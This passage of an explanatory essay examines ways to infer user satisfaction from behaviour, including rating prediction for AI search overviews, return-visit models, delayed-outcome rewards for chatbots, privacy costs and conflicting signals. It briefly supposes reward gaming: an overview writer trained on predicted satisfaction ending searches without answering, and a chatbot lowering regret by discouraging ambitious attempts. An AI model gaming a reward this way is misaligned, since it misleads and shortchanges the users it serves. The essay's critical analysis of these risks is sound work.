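The researchers also rewarded the model for interpreting the most important actions the way a stronger model had. To find those actions, they removed actions one at a time and selected those whose removal changed the stronger model's predicted rating by at least one point.

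They trained and tested the program on 6,589 searches in which users had rated the overview. On the 1,318 kept for testing, its predictions had a correlation of 0.46 with the actual ratings and were wrong by about 1.1 points on average. Among earlier methods, the best correlation was about 0.41 and the smallest average error was about 1.2 points. In a version without this training, leaving out the behaviour lowered the correlation from 0.41 to 0.35, so the behaviour added something the program couldn't get from the overview's text. Leaving out the text instead lowered the correlation to 0.36.

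A correlation of 0.46 accounts for about 21 per cent of the variation in ratings, so these predictions, like those from feed surveys, are more useful for estimating averages than for assessing any one user.

The program also inherits the faults of the ratings, including their noise and their dependence on the wording of the question. A user who believes a confident but false overview may stop searching and give it 5 out of 5, and a program that predicted her rating perfectly would also give it 5. Wang, Shi and colleagues suggest, as future work, using predicted satisfaction as a reward for the system that writes the overviews. Such a system might learn to write overviews that end the user's search, whether or not they answer the question.

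### Counting return visits

People's later actions can partly show how they feel about their earlier ones, because by then they know how those turned out. *System-2 Recommenders*, a 2024 paper by Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues that *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) cites, aims to separate the utility of content from engagement with it. It uses temporal point processes, models of when events such as visits occur. The idea is that content of lasting value keeps bringing people back after the pull of merely gripping content would have worn off.

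In an invented example, a gripping clip raises a user's rate of visits by one a day, and the effect halves every day. A useful article raises the rate by only 0.1 a day, but the effect halves every thirty days. In the first 24 hours, the clip adds about 0.7 visits and the article about 0.1. Over the long run, the clip adds about 1.4 and the article about 4.3. A company that measured only the first day would wrongly promote the clip. To learn the difference from real logs, a program needs months of data and must separate the overlapping effects of everything the user saw.

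A long absence can also have more than one cause. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models a user's rate of visits as rising when the content is worth enough to her and falling when it isn't. On its own, this would imply that good recommendations increase the rate without limit, so the model also assumes that heavy use depletes a user's interest. A user who stays away for a week may have disliked what she saw and need better content, or she may have had too much of it and need a break.

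Return visits are still voluntary actions and have the same weaknesses as other voluntary actions. Students came back to TikTok every day, although many would have paid to have it shut down for everyone. Good service can also end the visits, since someone who fixes a dripping tap after watching a clear video may have no reason to return. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) aims to increase long-term engagement, which a company can do without making its users better off. Return visits therefore seem most useful for products that people continue to need and can easily leave, such as a news service.

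### Waiting for the outcome

Anderson and colleagues propose rewarding chatbots for how people fare after the conversation, such as whether they have less regret, make steady progress towards a goal or hold more accurate beliefs. A developer would measure these outcomes days or weeks later, sometimes with questionnaires that psychologists have already validated, and would judge a whole series of conversations instead of single replies. The researchers want companies to offer this as an optional mode. The user would choose whether the chatbot should carry out her requests, think problems through with her or challenge her, and she could always overrule it.

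Anderson and colleagues argue for this mode but report no experiment with it. The closest evidence comes from Liang and colleagues, who trained a shopping chatbot on ratings given after a simulated purchase. Real people who used it felt far less regret, but the outcomes were immediate and easy to judge. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that feedback becomes sparser and noisier as the delay grows, and that training then tends to be driven by whatever signal is plentiful.

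Suppose 100,000 people each receive 300 replies in a month, and one person in a hundred answers a follow-up survey. The company would get 1,000 survey answers and, if users give hearts as often as Meta AI's users did, 30,000 hearts.

A chatbot could also reduce regret in ways nobody wants. It might discourage a user from applying for a difficult job, since she is unlikely to regret an attempt she never made. Some harms would also not show up in users' answers. Denton and colleagues cite research in which people who used AI to cover a gap in their skills came away with a false sense of competence. Such a user might sincerely report progress a month later, and only a test without the chatbot would show that she had learned little.

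### What the machine has to record

*Face and context integration in emotion inference is limited and variable* mentions a forecast that the industry building machines to read people's inner states from non-verbal behaviour will grow to $37.1 billion. Combining signals means collecting more data about people. An expression alone is often ambiguous, so a machine that used Wu and colleagues' formula would also need data on what the person had done, what she had expected and how she felt beforehand, a more intimate record than a photograph or a receipt.

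Methods that don't use cameras can be intrusive too. The search logs in the study of AI overviews include what was on the user's screen, how long it stayed there and what she searched for next. If her query was about a lump or a divorce, the logs may reveal more than her face would.

Asking people directly would sometimes avoid the problem. Before a customer buys a product, a shop could ask what she hopes it will do, and a month later it could ask whether the product did so. Her purchase and two short answers would provide much of the information the formula needs. This wouldn't require a camera, and she could refuse to answer. But people grow tired of questions, and those who answer may differ from those who don't.

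### When the signals disagree

Suppose a woman opens an app every day but rates it 1 out of 5. The machine starts with a 50 per cent probability that she values the app. Under its assumptions, 90 per cent of people who value the app open it daily and 10 per cent give it the lowest rating, while 60 per cent of people who don't value it give it the lowest rating. The machine also needs a figure for how often people who don't value the app open it daily anyway.

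If the answer is 40 per cent, because the app is hard to put down, there is only a 27 per cent chance that she values it. If the answer is 5 per cent, the chance is 75 per cent. A designer who picks one of these figures largely decides whether her behaviour or her rating counts for more, even though the figure may look like a technical setting. More logs of the same kind won't supply the figure, for the reason given by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. An experiment that interrupts people or pays them to stop can provide some evidence, as it did with Facebook.

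Even with the right number, some conflicts would remain. People who left Facebook felt slightly better but knew less about the news. Someone still has to decide how to weigh one against the other, and two users could reasonably disagree.

A machine could let users decide in advance whether it should go by what they say or what they do. For example, a user might tell it in the morning that if she is still watching videos at midnight, it should follow her morning instructions rather than infer what she wants from her watching. But at midnight she may tell it to ignore those instructions, so the designer will have to choose which request the machine obeys.
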